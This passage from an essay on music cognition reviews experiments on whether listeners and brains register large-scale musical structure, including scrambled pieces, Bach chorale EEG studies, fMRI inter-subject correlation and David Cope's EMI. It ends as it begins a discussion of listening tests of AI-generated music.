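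In 1998, Tillmann, Bigand and Madurell gave listeners a more active task, a musical jigsaw puzzle in which they had to rebuild a 20-second minuet from sections that ended in different cadences. Musicians and nonmusicians both understood what each cadence did locally, but they made more mistakes when they had to interpret a cadence in light of the whole piece, for example to work out where its section belonged. These mistakes are notable because the piece was short and the participants were trying to find its order, not just rating how it sounded.

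Tests of memory also found little effect of reordering. In one, Tillmann and Bigand asked people to spot a short excerpt while a minuet played, or to say afterwards whether they had heard it. Scrambling the minuet had a weak effect, and only when the segments were as short as one bar. In another, Bigand and colleagues joined excerpts from a piece, in a coherent or incoherent order, into sequences averaging 90 seconds. The order did not affect how well people later recognized the excerpts.

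### Telling sensitivity from bias

After the 1996 experiment with reversed chunks, Tillmann and Bigand explained the manipulation to their participants and asked which version they had heard. Only 43% of the people who had heard the reversed versions answered correctly. Lalitte and Bigand (2006), in *Music in the Moment*, take this to mean that those listeners were unaware of the incoherence. However, almost everyone who had heard the original said so. If people could not tell the difference, both groups should have said "reversed" equally often.

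In signal detection theory, a listener who calls a scrambled piece "scrambled" scores a hit, and one who calls an intact piece "scrambled" makes a false alarm. A high hit rate alone is weak evidence that a listener can detect scrambling, because someone who says "scrambled" every time will score 100%. The better evidence is how far the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate.

The theory imagines that each piece gives the listener some amount of evidence of disorder, and that the listener says "scrambled" when it exceeds a threshold. Intact pieces produce a bell curve of such amounts, and scrambled pieces produce a second curve, usually assumed to have the same width, centred further along the scale. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". It can be calculated as

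d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half the curve lies below its centre, and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the listener cannot tell the two kinds of piece apart. With a d′ of 1 and no bias towards either answer, a listener would be right 69% of the time. Raising the threshold lowers both hits and false alarms but leaves d′ the same.

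For the reversed chunks, the hit rate was 43%. If "almost everyone" means 95% of the other group, the false-alarm rate was 5%, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. A false-alarm rate of 10% would give 1.1. These are rough calculations from two small groups, not figures that Tillmann and Bigand published. They suggest that listeners could hear a fair amount of the difference but needed a lot of evidence before they would call the music reversed. The explanation may also have made people reconsider what they had heard, so the question may have brought out an impression they would not have formed while listening.

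### Blaming the sound engineer

Lalitte and Bigand suspected that classical music might be poorly suited to testing whether people hear large-scale form. The few studies that had found evidence that they do had used contemporary pieces. In one, by Clarke and Krumhansl in 1990, listeners divided Stockhausen's *Klavierstück IX* at two main points that matched its three sections. They could also judge roughly where in the piece an excerpt came from.

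Lalitte and Bigand used the first three minutes of six twentieth-century pieces, three of them popular (a blues-rock instrumental, a jazz standard and a piece of world music) and three of them contemporary concert works by Ligeti, Xenakis and Leroux. All six developed in a clear direction, for instance by growing louder or denser. The researchers cut each excerpt into 28 or 29 chunks of about six seconds and rearranged them, leaving the first and last in place. They avoided joins that broke the beat or created obvious clashes.

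Twenty advanced conservatory students and 20 psychology students without musical training heard all six originals and all six scrambled versions. Lalitte and Bigand told them that two sound engineers, only one of them a musical expert, had tried to reassemble the pieces from fragments. Listeners pressed a key whenever they heard a faulty join. After each piece, they rated how much they liked it and guessed which engineer had assembled it.

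Listeners found very few of the faulty joins. In scrambled popular music they pressed the key about five times per piece, equivalent to 17% of the joins, and in contemporary music the figure was 13%. Many of these presses may have been guesses, since listeners also pressed the key two or three times during an original piece. Treating each join as a separate yes-or-no question gives a d′ of about 0.5 for popular music and 0.2 for contemporary music, but these values are only approximate because listeners could press the key at any time.

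Answers to the question about the engineers showed a much clearer difference. The percentages below are from Lalitte and Bigand's paper. The d′ values are not in the paper and were calculated from those percentages with the formula.

| Listeners and music | Blamed the inexperienced engineer for the original | Blamed the inexperienced engineer for the scrambled version | d′ (own calculation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
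| Nonmusicians, popular | 17% | 47% | 0.9 |
| Musicians, popular | 32% | 73% | 1.1 |
| Nonmusicians, contemporary | 52% | 75% | 0.6 |
| Musicians, contemporary | 22% | 48% | 0.7 |

For the musicians' answers on popular music, z(0.73) is 0.61 and z(0.32) is −0.47, so d′ is 1.08. These values come from the pooled answers of 20 people with different thresholds, and such pooling usually makes d′ somewhat too low.

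The results for the scrambled versions are misleading on their own. Nonmusicians blamed the inexperienced engineer for 47% of the scrambled popular pieces, which looks like guessing, but for only 17% of the originals. They blamed that engineer even more often for intact contemporary pieces (52%), which they disliked, and this dislike probably affected their verdicts. The musicians, who were more familiar with contemporary music, had the opposite tendency. The d′ values remove most of the effect of this difference in taste, and by that measure the two groups look quite similar.

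Scrambling also made people like the popular music slightly less. On a 20-point scale, the average rating fell from 14.2 to 13.3 for nonmusicians and from 13.2 to 11.6 for musicians. Scrambling had no reliable effect on how much they liked the contemporary pieces.

Lalitte and Bigand conclude that listeners are moderately sensitive to large-scale structure. I think this goes a little too far, because local faults could explain the verdicts about the engineers. Some of the joins that people detected most often involved a sudden change in loudness, timbre or tempo. Others were more abstract, such as an interrupted chord progression or a development that arrived too early, but even an interrupted progression can be a fairly local fault. In theory, someone who combined independent evidence from 27 joins with a d′ of 0.5 each would reach a d′ of about 2.6 for the whole piece. The actual value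 was around 1, so listeners could have reached it by noticing a few rough joins, without any sense of the overall form.

### Memory and prediction in scrambled piano music

Cassano-Coleman, Izen and Piazza (2025) avoided many of these problems in *Listeners Systematically Integrate Hierarchical Tonal Context, Regardless of Musical Training*. They used piano pieces from Tchaikovsky's *Album for the Young*, either intact or scrambled in segments of one, two or eight bars. All versions had the same piano sound, tempo and volume.

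Williams, Iordan and colleagues (2026) later used the same music with pianists in a brain scanner, in *Hierarchical neural integration of musical structure during expert performance*. They explain that scrambling the composition avoids the sudden changes in loudness or tempo that cutting up a recording can leave at the joins. They also found that pitch height and rhythmic density did not jump significantly more at the joins than at comparable points in the intact music. Cassano-Coleman told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Even Nonmusicians Pick Up on Music's Context*, that the scrambled music sounds smooth but "doesn't make sense".

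Dolan (2026), in *Your brain might understand music theory better than you think*, describes the four experiments:

- **Memory.** 108 people, half of them musicians with at least five years of training, heard a 16-second prompt. They then had a second and a half to say which of two short clips had appeared in it.
- **Prediction.** Another 108 people heard a 14-second prompt and chose which of two clips continued it best.
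- **Segmentation.** 95 people listened to one-minute pieces and pressed a key whenever they heard a meaningful change.
- **Labelling.** 108 people from the first two experiments heard one-minute pieces and tried to identify how finely each one had been scrambled.

Memory and prediction both improved as more of the context stayed intact, at similar rates in musicians and nonmusicians. Musicians remembered more overall but were no better at predicting. The University of Rochester's *Are humans predisposed to understand the complexities of music* describes prediction prompts with eight bars of intact context and others scrambled every two bars or every bar. Someone who relied only on the last bar or two would gain little from having eight bars in the right order, so the improvement suggests that people used a longer stretch of the music.

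In the segmentation experiment, people pressed the key more often as the scrambling became finer, and their presses tended to fall at the new joins. In intact music, musicians and non-musicians both marked eight-bar phrases as events, and musicians also tended to mark longer, 16-bar units. This is some evidence that training helps people follow music over longer spans, though it made little difference to prediction.

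Musicians were also better at labelling the amount of scrambling. The gap between using structure and being able to describe it fits earlier research. *Cognitive representation of "musical fractals"* (2017) notes that expertise seems to matter more for explicit decisions than for perception.

### Why the newer results differ

Timescale is part of the answer. The memory and prediction prompts lasted no more than 16 seconds, and Farbood's listeners could remember a key for at least that long. Cook's positive result also came from a very short excerpt. The newer experiments therefore do not show that listeners would notice if a sonata ended in the wrong key several minutes after it began, so they do not overturn the older results on that question.

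Timescale cannot explain the 1996 experiment, though, because reversing six-second chunks also destroys relations across ten or fifteen seconds. The difference in task seems more important there. Tillmann and Bigand asked listeners for their impressions of the music, while Cassano-Coleman and colleagues asked questions with right answers. A listener can use the order of the bars to predict the next one without finding ordered music more expressive, and can also lose track of the order and still enjoy each passage.

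The older memory tests with minuets also found weak effects or none, so testing listeners' memory instead of asking their opinion is not enough by itself to produce a strong effect. The newer experiments had more participants than many of the older ones, and they compared several degrees of scrambling, which makes a gradual improvement easier to detect. Repeating the older memory tests with the newer materials could show how much of the difference in results comes from the music.

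Small changes in how listeners are asked to rate music can affect the results. While designing her study, Farbood asked a few musicians to rate "harmonic stability" instead of "harmonic tension". Any cadence tended to get the maximum rating for stability, even just after an abrupt move to a remote key, so stability ratings, unlike tension ratings, did not depend on the earlier key. She describes a similar case involving two other studies. Bigand and Parncutt defined tension for their listeners as a feeling that the music must continue, and found that large-scale harmony had only a weak influence on it. Lerdahl and Krumhansl later used some of the same music but left tension undefined, and found a closer fit with Lerdahl's hierarchical model.

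Surface cues could have distorted the older results in either direction. A jump in loudness where two parts are joined makes scrambling easier to detect for reasons unrelated to form. But an expressive recording gives listeners so much to react to from moment to moment that their ratings may hardly depend on the order of its parts. A uniform piano sound gives them less to react to apart from the notes, so the effect of order may be easier to detect.

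Hearing both versions should also help listeners detect scrambling. In signal detection theory, a listener with a d′ of 1 who is right 69% of the time when judging single pieces would be right 76% of the time when choosing which of two versions is scrambled. Tillmann and Bigand gave each person only one version in 1996, so nobody could compare the two. But Cook's students heard both endings and still had no clear preference except in the shortest excerpt, though they may have noticed a difference without caring about it. In Lalitte and Bigand's experiment, hearing the original first also did not significantly improve listeners' verdicts on the scrambled version.

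### Coherence as the default assumption

People listening to Mozart can reasonably assume that the movement is in the right order, because it nearly always is. Signal detection theory shows how strongly this expectation can affect their answers. Suppose a listener's ability to tell scrambled pieces from intact ones is fixed at a d′ of 1, and the listener wants to be right as often as possible. If half of all pieces are scrambled, a listener using the best threshold detects 69% of the scrambled ones. That falls to less than 5% if one piece in ten is scrambled, and to practically none if one in a hundred is.

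This may be why so many people who had heard reversed chunks said that they had heard the original. It also suggests why Lalitte and Bigand's cover story was useful. Listeners who believed that an engineer had reassembled every piece, possibly badly, had less reason to assume that anything odd was intentional. An audience that does not complain about a piece may have heard nothing wrong, or may have heard something odd and assumed that the composer intended it. The same audience could seem much more perceptive if asked to choose between two versions or predict the next bar.

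Warning people about scrambling does not remove every bias. In the labelling experiment, participants knew that a piece might be intact or scrambled at any of three levels. Both groups did worst on the intact and one-bar versions and best on the two-bar and eight-bar versions in between. Those middle levels may be easier to recognize. But people who are unsure often avoid the extreme answers on a scale, and this habit alone would raise their scores in the middle and lower them at both ends. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how often people gave each label when it was wrong.

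## Experiments that break only a distant relation, and brain recordings of scrambled music

Scrambling a piece breaks distant relations, but at every join it also places notes side by side that were originally apart. A locally matched comparison avoids most of this problem by leaving the test passage unchanged and altering something earlier, so the same notes can be a fitting ending in one version and a wrong one in the other. In *Processing of hierarchical syntactic structure in music*, Koelsch, Rohrmeier and colleagues (2013) made such a comparison from Bach chorales and recorded listeners' brain responses to the last chord.

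### Changing the opening of a chorale

Each excerpt has two phrases. In an excerpt in G major, the first phrase begins in G and pauses on a D major chord, which sounds unfinished in that key. The second phrase passes through another key, such as C major, and ends with a cadence on G. The keys follow an ABA pattern, and the final G returns to the opening key and resolves the D chord that ended the first phrase.

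Koelsch and colleagues transposed the first phrase and left the second alone. In one of the two chorales, BWV 373, they moved the first phrase down by a fourth:

| Version | First phrase | Second phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Begins in G, pauses on D | Passes through C, ends on G |
| Altered | Begins in D, pauses on A | Passes through C, ends on G |

The second phrase sounds identical in both versions, so someone who began listening there could not tell them apart. A table of chord transitions would also give the final G the same probability in each.

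The experiment used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage at electrodes on the scalp. Most of the voltage recorded after a single chord is unrelated to it, so researchers play the chord many times and average the recordings. This leaves the part of the signal that consistently follows the chord.

In both the 12 musicians and the 12 nonmusicians tested, the response to the final chord depended on which opening they had heard. Akrami and Moghimi (2017), who later repeated the experiment in Iran, describe the original result in *Culture Modulates the Brain Response to Harmonic Violations*. After the altered opening, the final chord produced a more negative voltage over both sides of the front of the head. This difference peaked about 200 milliseconds after the chord began, and a second difference followed between 500 and 850 milliseconds.

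A response at 200 milliseconds is probably too early to reflect a considered opinion. Participants in the Iranian version watched a silent film and pressed a button whenever a bassoon replaced the piano in one of the voices, so they were not supposed to be thinking about harmony.

Akrami and Moghimi afterwards asked the listeners for their opinions, which hardly differed between the versions. On a nine-point scale of how conclusive the final chord sounded, the altered Bach chorale scored about a quarter of a point below the original. A distant relation can affect how the brain responds to a chord and still make almost no difference to how people rate it, which helps explain why Nicholas Cook's students, who only gave ratings, seemed so indifferent to the final key.

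### What the chorale design does not control

The altered version also changes the join between the two phrases, with an A major chord instead of D major leading into the second. If listeners found this join odd and were still reacting to it at the final chord, their reaction could be mistaken for a response to missing closure.

Akrami and Moghimi compared the voltage after the final chord with the voltage in the 200 milliseconds before it, which removes any slow shift left over from the join but not a change in attention. An odd join might make people listen more closely for the next few seconds, which could enlarge their response to every chord in the second phrase. The earlier chords in that phrase can help check for this because they are also identical in both versions and come sooner after the join. A lingering reaction to the join should therefore affect them at least as much as the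 final chord.

A listener could also respond to the altered opening without knowing what key it was in. The notes of the final G major chord (G, B and D) all belong to D major, the key of the altered opening, as well. But a phrase in G usually emphasizes those notes more than a phrase in D does, so someone with only a rough memory of which notes had been common might find the chord slightly more familiar in the original.

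Repetition is another concern. Each participant in Iran heard each version of each excerpt 60 times, five times in each of the 12 major keys. Averaging the brain recordings requires this many repetitions, but they also let people learn the particular piece. Akrami and Moghimi suggest that this may be one reason musicians and nonmusicians responded alike.

Despite these problems, the design isolates a distant relation much better than scrambling does, and researchers have since applied it to AI models.

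### A tree or a fading memory of the key

Koelsch and colleagues concluded that listeners process nested, hierarchical structure in music, much as they do in language. Their result is good evidence that something from the first phrase still influences the response to the last chord, but weaker evidence that listeners represent that structure as a tree. A listener who only compared the final chord with a fading memory of the opening key could produce the same result.

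Such a memory should last long enough, since listeners in Farbood's and Spyra's experiments could remember a key for at least 15 seconds. Ma, Ding and colleagues later used simplified versions of the same two chorales in *Differences in Neurocognitive Mechanisms Underlying the Processing of Center-Embedded and Non–embedded Musical* (2018). They played 136 sequences in about 40 minutes, so each took less than 18 seconds on average, and the music was away from its opening key for only part of that time. The fading-memory account therefore predicts the result that Koelsch and colleagues found.

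The form of the brain response also shows only that the chord was unexpected, not how the listener arrived at the expectation. Nakai, Daikoku and Oseki (2026), in *The neurobiology of human sequential signal prediction*, review evidence that a similar early negative response follows notes that are merely improbable after the previous one.

Nakai and colleagues count the chorale experiment as evidence of structural processing, because the local sequence stayed the same. But the chorales leave the home key once and come back within seconds, so a listener has only one key to remember. Nakai and colleagues think the brain probably both learns which events tend to follow which and compresses familiar sequences into nested units.

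Making the second phrase longer would help somewhat. A response that weakened steadily with each extra second would suggest fading memory, but it would not rule out that the listener builds a tree, because the tree also has to be kept in memory.

### When another key gets in the way

Ma and colleagues tested whether an excursion to another key makes the return to the home key harder to process. They treat the excursion as nested inside the home key, like a clause inside a sentence. They reduced the chorales to plain chords in an even rhythm and made two versions of each, one that kept the excursion and one that stayed in the home key throughout. Both versions ended on the same chord, in the key they began in.

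The listeners were 18 people with at least ten years of training in Western music and 18 with no formal training, all raised in China. In the untrained group, the final chord produced a larger negative response between 125 and 225 milliseconds after an excursion than without one (p = 0.004, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in a thousand). The untrained group also showed a difference between 500 and 650 milliseconds, but the overall test behind it fell just short of significance. The trained group showed no reliable difference in either period.

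Ma and colleagues suggest that processing the second key interferes with memory of the first. They present this as difficulty in connecting the parts of a nested structure, but the simple key-memory account predicts the same interference, because a new key would weaken memory of the old one whether or not the listener had nested one within the other.

The experiment also cannot separate local from distant effects, because the second phrases differ. In the version without an excursion, the music just before the final chord stays in the home key, so even a listener who has forgotten the opening may expect that chord more strongly. Koelsch and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the first phrase instead.

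An earlier experiment by Ma's group used final chords that fit the context poorly. When the music stayed in one key, listeners with moderate or high proficiency in Western music responded to these chords. After an excursion into another key, only the most proficient did. The two experiments suggest that training helps people keep a key in mind while the music is in another. Koelsch's nonmusicians seemed to manage this without training, but they had probably heard a great deal of Western music.

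### The same structure in familiar and unfamiliar music

The Iranian experiment tested this kind of familiarity directly. A professional composer wrote an excerpt with the rhythms, ornaments and melodic style of Iranian music but the same underlying tree as BWV 373. Akrami and Moghimi moved its first phrase down a fourth, as Koelsch and colleagues had done with the Bach. Twelve musicians trained in Iranian music and 12 nonmusicians heard both pieces.

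For the Iranian excerpt, the altered opening made the response to the final chord more negative, first at around 230 milliseconds (F(1,22) = 4.45, p < 0.05) and again between 750 and 950 milliseconds (F(1,22) = 8.16, p < 0.01). Both results come from a follow-up analysis of electrodes over the middle of the head. In the main analysis, which covered the front and back, only the later difference was significant. For the Bach chorale, the early differences were in the same direction but not significant.

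These results do not prove that the listeners detected the distant relation only in familiar music, because Akrami and Moghimi analysed the two excerpts separately and did not report a direct test of whether the Iranian effect was larger. One effect can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two are nearly the same size.

The ratings from a follow-up experiment are more convincing. Twenty-eight new nonmusicians rated how conclusive the endings sounded. Half heard the original Bach, and half heard a simplified arrangement that moved in block chords like the Iranian piece.

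| Group | Drop in rating, altered Bach | Drop in rating, altered Iranian excerpt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heard the original Bach | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Heard the simplified Bach | 0.17 | 0.54 |

The drops were significant only for the Iranian excerpt, so the Bach's more complicated texture does not seem to have been the main obstacle. But with only one piece from each tradition, some other difference between the pieces could explain the result.

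Akrami and Moghimi argue that memory cannot fully explain the result, because the first and last chords were equally far apart in both pieces. This rules out only an explanation in which memory fades at the same rate for all music. People usually find familiar material easier to take in and remember, so an Iranian listener may form a firmer impression of the opening key in Iranian music and remember more of it at the end.

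### Nested tone sequences

A listener can follow a chorale that leaves its home key once by remembering only that key. But a piece could go from G to C to F and then return through C to G. A listener who remembered only the opening key could check the return to G, but would have to follow the nesting to check the earlier return to C as well. Cheung and colleagues tested this kind of nesting with artificial sequences instead of real music.

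They paired each three-note motif with another, such as a rising arpeggio with the same arpeggio falling. A sequence presented two or three motifs and then their partners in reverse order. With three motifs, the pattern was A₃ A₂ A₁ B₁ B₂ B₃, where each B is the partner of the A with the same number. The pitch of each motif varied at random, so listeners had to recognize its shape rather than match notes. The longest sequences took 8.25 seconds.

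About three quarters of the musicians learned the rule from examples, and they returned several weeks later to judge 144 new sequences in a brain scanner. The 17 people in the final analysis had an average sensitivity of 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Sequences that broke the rule produced more activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region at the side of the frontal lobe. Its counterpart on the left includes Broca's area, which is important for grammar. The difference remained when Cheung and colleagues counted only errors in B₂ and B₃, which are not next to their partners.

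A listener could have caught even these errors without following the nesting, just by remembering which kinds of motif had appeared, in any order. Whenever Cheung and colleagues put in the wrong kind, they chose one that had not yet appeared in the sequence. They recognize the need for a further test in which the right partners come back in the wrong order.

The participants' descriptions afterwards are better evidence that they knew the order. Seven described the rule as a mirror, four mentioned symmetry, five said the second half reversed or inverted the first, and one described a tree. But a person could also produce a mirror pattern by memorizing a list and going through it backwards. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge the argument that sequential processing would be a simpler explanation, and they are cautious about extending their conclusion to music in general. The participants were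 trained musicians applying a rule they had deliberately learned, so the experiment shows much more about what people can do with short sequences than about what they do at a concert.

The location of the activity adds little evidence on this point. Nakai and colleagues note that the inferior frontal gyrus takes part in many mental functions, so two tasks can activate it for unrelated reasons.

### How inter-subject correlation works

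The chorales and tone sequences last only seconds. To study longer stretches of music, researchers have gone back to scrambling, but they now scan listeners' brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) instead of asking for their opinions. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity by a few seconds.

A common way to analyse these recordings is inter-subject correlation, which measures how similarly people's brains respond while they hear the same music. The calculation for one small region of the brain has three steps:

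1. Take one listener's signal over the whole piece, and average the signals from the same region in all the other listeners.
2. Calculate the correlation between the two. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated.
3. Repeat this for every listener and average the results.

If xⱼ is listener j's signal and x̄₋ⱼ is the average of the other listeners' signals, the result for N listeners is R = (1/N) Σ corr(xⱼ, x̄₋ⱼ). Researchers say a region with a high R responds reliably.

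Researchers can scramble music to study a brain region's temporal receptive window, the stretch of time before a response during which sounds can still affect it. A region with a short window should respond to each bar the same way regardless of what came before, so its responses should be reliable in any version. A region with a long window may respond less reliably when the earlier music is out of order.

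The second half of this reasoning has a gap, because a region whose reliability does not fall may still have a long memory. Everyone in a given condition hears the same scrambled version, so a region that tracked the average loudness of the last 30 seconds could respond just as reliably to scrambled music as to the original. Reliability falls only if the disorder makes people's responses weaker or less alike. A fall is therefore good evidence that order matters to a region.

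A high inter-subject correlation also doesn't show what the listeners' brain signals have in common, or whether the listeners understood the music. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in each person's signal is shared with everyone else and the rest is private. One listener's correlation with the average of 14 others would then be about 0.45, whether the shared part reflected the form of the piece, its loudness, or boredom that everyone felt at the same moment. Conversely, two experts could understand a fugue equally well but follow different voices, which would lower their correlation.

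### Brahms and a spoken story

In *The neural processing of hierarchical structure in music and speech*, Farbood, Heeger and colleagues (2015) applied this method to the first four and a quarter minutes of the finale of Brahms's First Piano Concerto. They cut a recording into bars, phrases or sections and shuffled the pieces. The analysis included 18 pianists who had taken lessons for an average of 16 years. For each version, the table lists the brain areas that responded reliably only when the music was at least that well ordered.

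| Version | Segments | Average segment | Areas that became reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Played backwards | – | – | Early auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex |
| Shuffled bars | 193 | 1.3 seconds | Much the same as backwards |
| Shuffled phrases | 40 | 6.3 seconds | Further along the upper temporal lobe |
| Shuffled sections | 7 | 38 seconds | More of the temporal lobe, and the right inferior frontal gyrus |
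| Intact | 1 | 4 minutes 15 seconds | Other frontal areas, and the left precuneus (towards the back of the brain) |

Farbood and colleagues had expected little or no difference beyond a few seconds, given the listening experiments of the time. They concluded that the areas at the top of this hierarchy process musical structure over minutes.

The evidence that some brain areas respond to musical structure lasting minutes depends on the weakest comparison in the experiment, between the intact music and the shuffled sections. Each pianist heard the set of versions twice, and the intact one always came first in the first set. Responses were systematically more reliable in the first set than in the second, so Farbood and colleagues analysed only the first. If reliability was already falling during that set, the intact version had an advantage from being played first. The order of the shuffled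 versions varied between pianists, so comparisons among those versions do not have this problem. The evidence that some areas respond differently to shuffled 38-second sections than to shuffled six-second phrases is therefore stronger.

The cuts themselves are another problem, because Farbood and colleagues shuffled an orchestral recording, and finer shuffling created more rough joins. They reduced the differences in loudness but still suspect that listeners found the tempo changes jarring. They also suggest that the dramatic contrasts in Brahms may explain why they found effects that earlier experiments with Baroque and Classical pieces had missed.

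Familiarity with the concerto is a less likely explanation. Seven pianists did not know it at all, and reliability was not consistently related to how well people knew it, though the sample was too small to be sure.

The team copied its method from an earlier experiment in which other participants heard a seven-minute spoken story, intact or shuffled by paragraph, sentence or word. Story and music both produced a progression from brain areas that needed little context to areas that needed a lot, but the two progressions only partly overlapped. The areas in the musical progression also responded reliably to speech, but beyond early auditory cortex, the areas in the story progression did not respond reliably to music at any timescale.

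This counts against a single brain system that follows every kind of long sequence. It is not decisive, because the two experiments tested different people and only the music group consisted of expert pianists. Testing for any shared rise and fall may also miss a more specific response to music.

### Section boundaries in intact music

In *High-Order Areas and Auditory Cortex Both Represent the High-Level Event Structure* (2022), Williams, Margulis and colleagues looked for brain areas that represent the sections of a piece of music. They reasoned that such an area should keep a fairly stable pattern of activity during each section and switch to another pattern when the next one begins.

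Twenty-five people lay in a brain scanner and listened to 16 jazz and classical excerpts, each 90 to 225 seconds long. Seven other people marked when they heard a meaningful change. The researchers then gave a hidden Markov model the number of sections in each excerpt, but not where they began, and used it to find the most likely switches in the brain recordings. A switch counted as a match if it fell within three seconds of a human mark, after allowing for the delay in blood flow.

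Matches were more common than expected by chance in auditory cortex and in three areas whose activity also follows the events of films and stories: the precuneus, the angular gyrus and the medial prefrontal cortex. All three belong to the default mode network, a group of regions that seem to combine information over long periods. Farbood and colleagues, by contrast, found little overlap there between stories and music. Williams and colleagues think their method is better at detecting stable patterns that switch suddenly.

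They also estimated the event length that best suited each area, which was about 26 seconds for the medial prefrontal cortex and between 13 and 15 seconds for the other three, including auditory cortex.

These boundaries provide little evidence about global coherence, because the music was never scrambled. A listener can notice a change from a piano solo to a drum solo without relating either to the opening, and the researchers had chosen excerpts with changes that untrained people would notice. Most of the boundaries coincided with changes in at least two acoustic features, such as timbre and rhythm. Some matches remained after the researchers statistically controlled for these features, so the brain responses were not just reactions to a new sound. But if someone rearranged whole sections of a piece, listeners could probably still hear most of the boundaries inside it easily.

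### Pianists playing scrambled Tchaikovsky

For their 2026 experiment, Williams and colleagues used the music from Tchaikovsky's *Album for the Young* that Cassano-Coleman and colleagues had played to listeners. The music was either intact or scrambled at the same three levels, in segments of eight bars (16 seconds), two bars (four seconds) or one bar (two seconds). Nine expert pianists sight-read it in the scanner on a specially built three-octave keyboard, keeping time with a metronome. Each version lasted four minutes. Four pianists heard themselves play, and five heard only the metronome.

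Scrambling affected the reliability of responses in many brain areas. The most consistent pattern was in motor and premotor cortex, where reliability tended to rise as more of the music stayed in order. The pianists played every version with about the same accuracy, so mistakes do not seem to explain this pattern. However, they might have chosen more similar fingerings when the music made sense, which would have made their movements more alike even if none of them was following the large-scale form.

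Reliability in the default mode network and the hippocampus, a region important for memory, rose from the two-bar version to the eight-bar version and again to the intact one, but it was also surprisingly high in the one-bar version, which had the least structure. Williams and colleagues suggest that the one-bar version was so surprising and required so much attention that the pianists' brains responded in similar ways. Cassano-Coleman's listeners had heard two-bar and eight-bar units as meaningful events, but not single bars. This fits the suggestion that the pianists were searching the one-bar version for patterns that were not there.

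The explanation is plausible, though the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result. It also makes the other results harder to interpret. If shared effort or surprise can make responses reliable when the music is chaotic, shared interest might do the same when the music is intact. Neither effect would require a representation of the whole piece.

A second analysis suggests that the pianists' brains were in different states during the two versions. Williams and colleagues measured how closely the activity of one region in some pianists followed the activity of a different region in others. Among the pianists who could hear themselves, the default mode network was much more closely connected with auditory, visual and motor areas when the music was intact than when it was heavily scrambled. This result comes from only four people, so it needs repeating with a larger group.

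Williams and colleagues assembled even the intact version from several sections of the suite, so the individual sections were coherent but the four-minute whole may not have been. The experiment is therefore better evidence about phrases and sections than about relations that span a whole piece, such as tonal closure.

The nine pianists played every version three times, but when the researchers asked afterwards how the music had been put together, none guessed that it was a real piece in scrambled order. One or two thought it was meant to sound weird, or that scientists had written it badly.

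## Listeners' judgements of machine-made music

Researchers can also test what listeners notice by playing them machine-composed music and asking who wrote it or how good it is. Machine-composed music has often done well in such tests. Some of the best-known early successes came from a program by the American composer David Cope, which did not use a neural network.

### Experiments in Musical Intelligence

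Cope began work on Experiments in Musical Intelligence, usually called EMI or Emmy, in the early 1980s. To imitate a composer, the program cut a collection of that composer's works into short fragments and joined them in a new order.

Emmy stored each fragment with the notes that followed it in the original, and could continue only with a fragment that began on those notes. If the melody of one bar of Bach led to a G, the next bar could come from any piece in the collection, as long as its melody began on G and the other voices also fitted. Bach had therefore written every move from the last notes of one fragment to the first notes of the next. This part of the program seems to have worked like a Markov model, and it made local fluency fairly easy to achieve.

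The program also labelled each fragment by its function in the music, using Cope's five categories of statement, preparation, extension, antecedent and consequent. An antecedent sets up an expectation, and a consequent resolves it. The label depended on context, so the same C major chord could be a statement at the start of a phrase and a consequent at the end. Phrases and sections had labels too. Emmy also searched for signatures, Cope's term for short patterns that recur across a composer's works, and kept them intact.

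The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter describes another technique, which he calls "templagiarism", in his essay *Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye* (2001). Emmy could take the plan of an existing piece, including where a passage returned and how far it had moved up or down in pitch, and fill that plan with different notes. A theme in one of Emmy's mazurkas might therefore return at a satisfying moment because Chopin had put a return there in the original.

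Other researchers criticized Cope for not publishing Emmy's full code or a complete description of the program, which makes it hard to tell how much each technique contributed. Cope also chose which pieces to release, so audiences heard only a selection of Emmy's output.

### The concert tests

At the University of Oregon in 1997, the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach. One was by Bach, one was by Emmy, and one was by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience voted that Emmy's piece was the real Bach and that Larson's was the computer's.

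Hofstadter ran a similar test at the Eastman School of Music with one mazurka by Chopin and one by Emmy. Many listeners, including members of the theory and composition faculty, mistook Emmy's mazurka for Chopin's. One listener found the Chopin charming but lacking in large-scale fluidity, and heard a natural, balanced form in Emmy's piece.

Short excerpts cannot explain this mistake, because the audience heard complete mazurkas. The vote cannot show whether the listener was right that Emmy's piece had a balanced form, or simply preferred the second piece and then looked for reasons. If the form was balanced, some of the credit may belong to whichever piece supplied the plan.

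These concerts also tested very few pieces. A hundred votes on one pair of mazurkas give a good estimate of how people respond to that pair, but a much weaker one of how they would respond to the rest of Emmy's music.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that a program could not write music like Chopin's or Bach's without living in the world and having feelings about it. After hearing Emmy, he considered three gloomy possibilities: that Chopin, music itself, or the human mind was shallower than he had thought. He could accept that people might be machines, but it troubled him that a mechanism vastly simpler than a person could produce music that moved him so deeply.

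Much of the depth that Hofstadter heard in Emmy's music may have been Chopin's own, because Emmy took its fragments and signatures, and sometimes the overall plan, from the composer it imitated. This only partly answers his worry, because Emmy's rules had still rearranged Chopin's music without destroying what listeners valued. The experiments in which people barely reacted to reordered music make this less surprising.

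### Rating excerpts of 20 to 30 seconds

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes two common kinds of listening test. In a rating test, people score generated music alongside human music or the output of other systems. In a musical Turing test, they judge whether a person or an AI system composed a piece.

*Deep learning's shallow gains* (Yin, Reuben, Stepney and Collins, 2023) reports a rating test of whether neural networks had improved on older methods. The test compared three neural systems, including Music Transformer, with MAIA Markov, a more recent program inspired by Emmy, and also included music by human composers.

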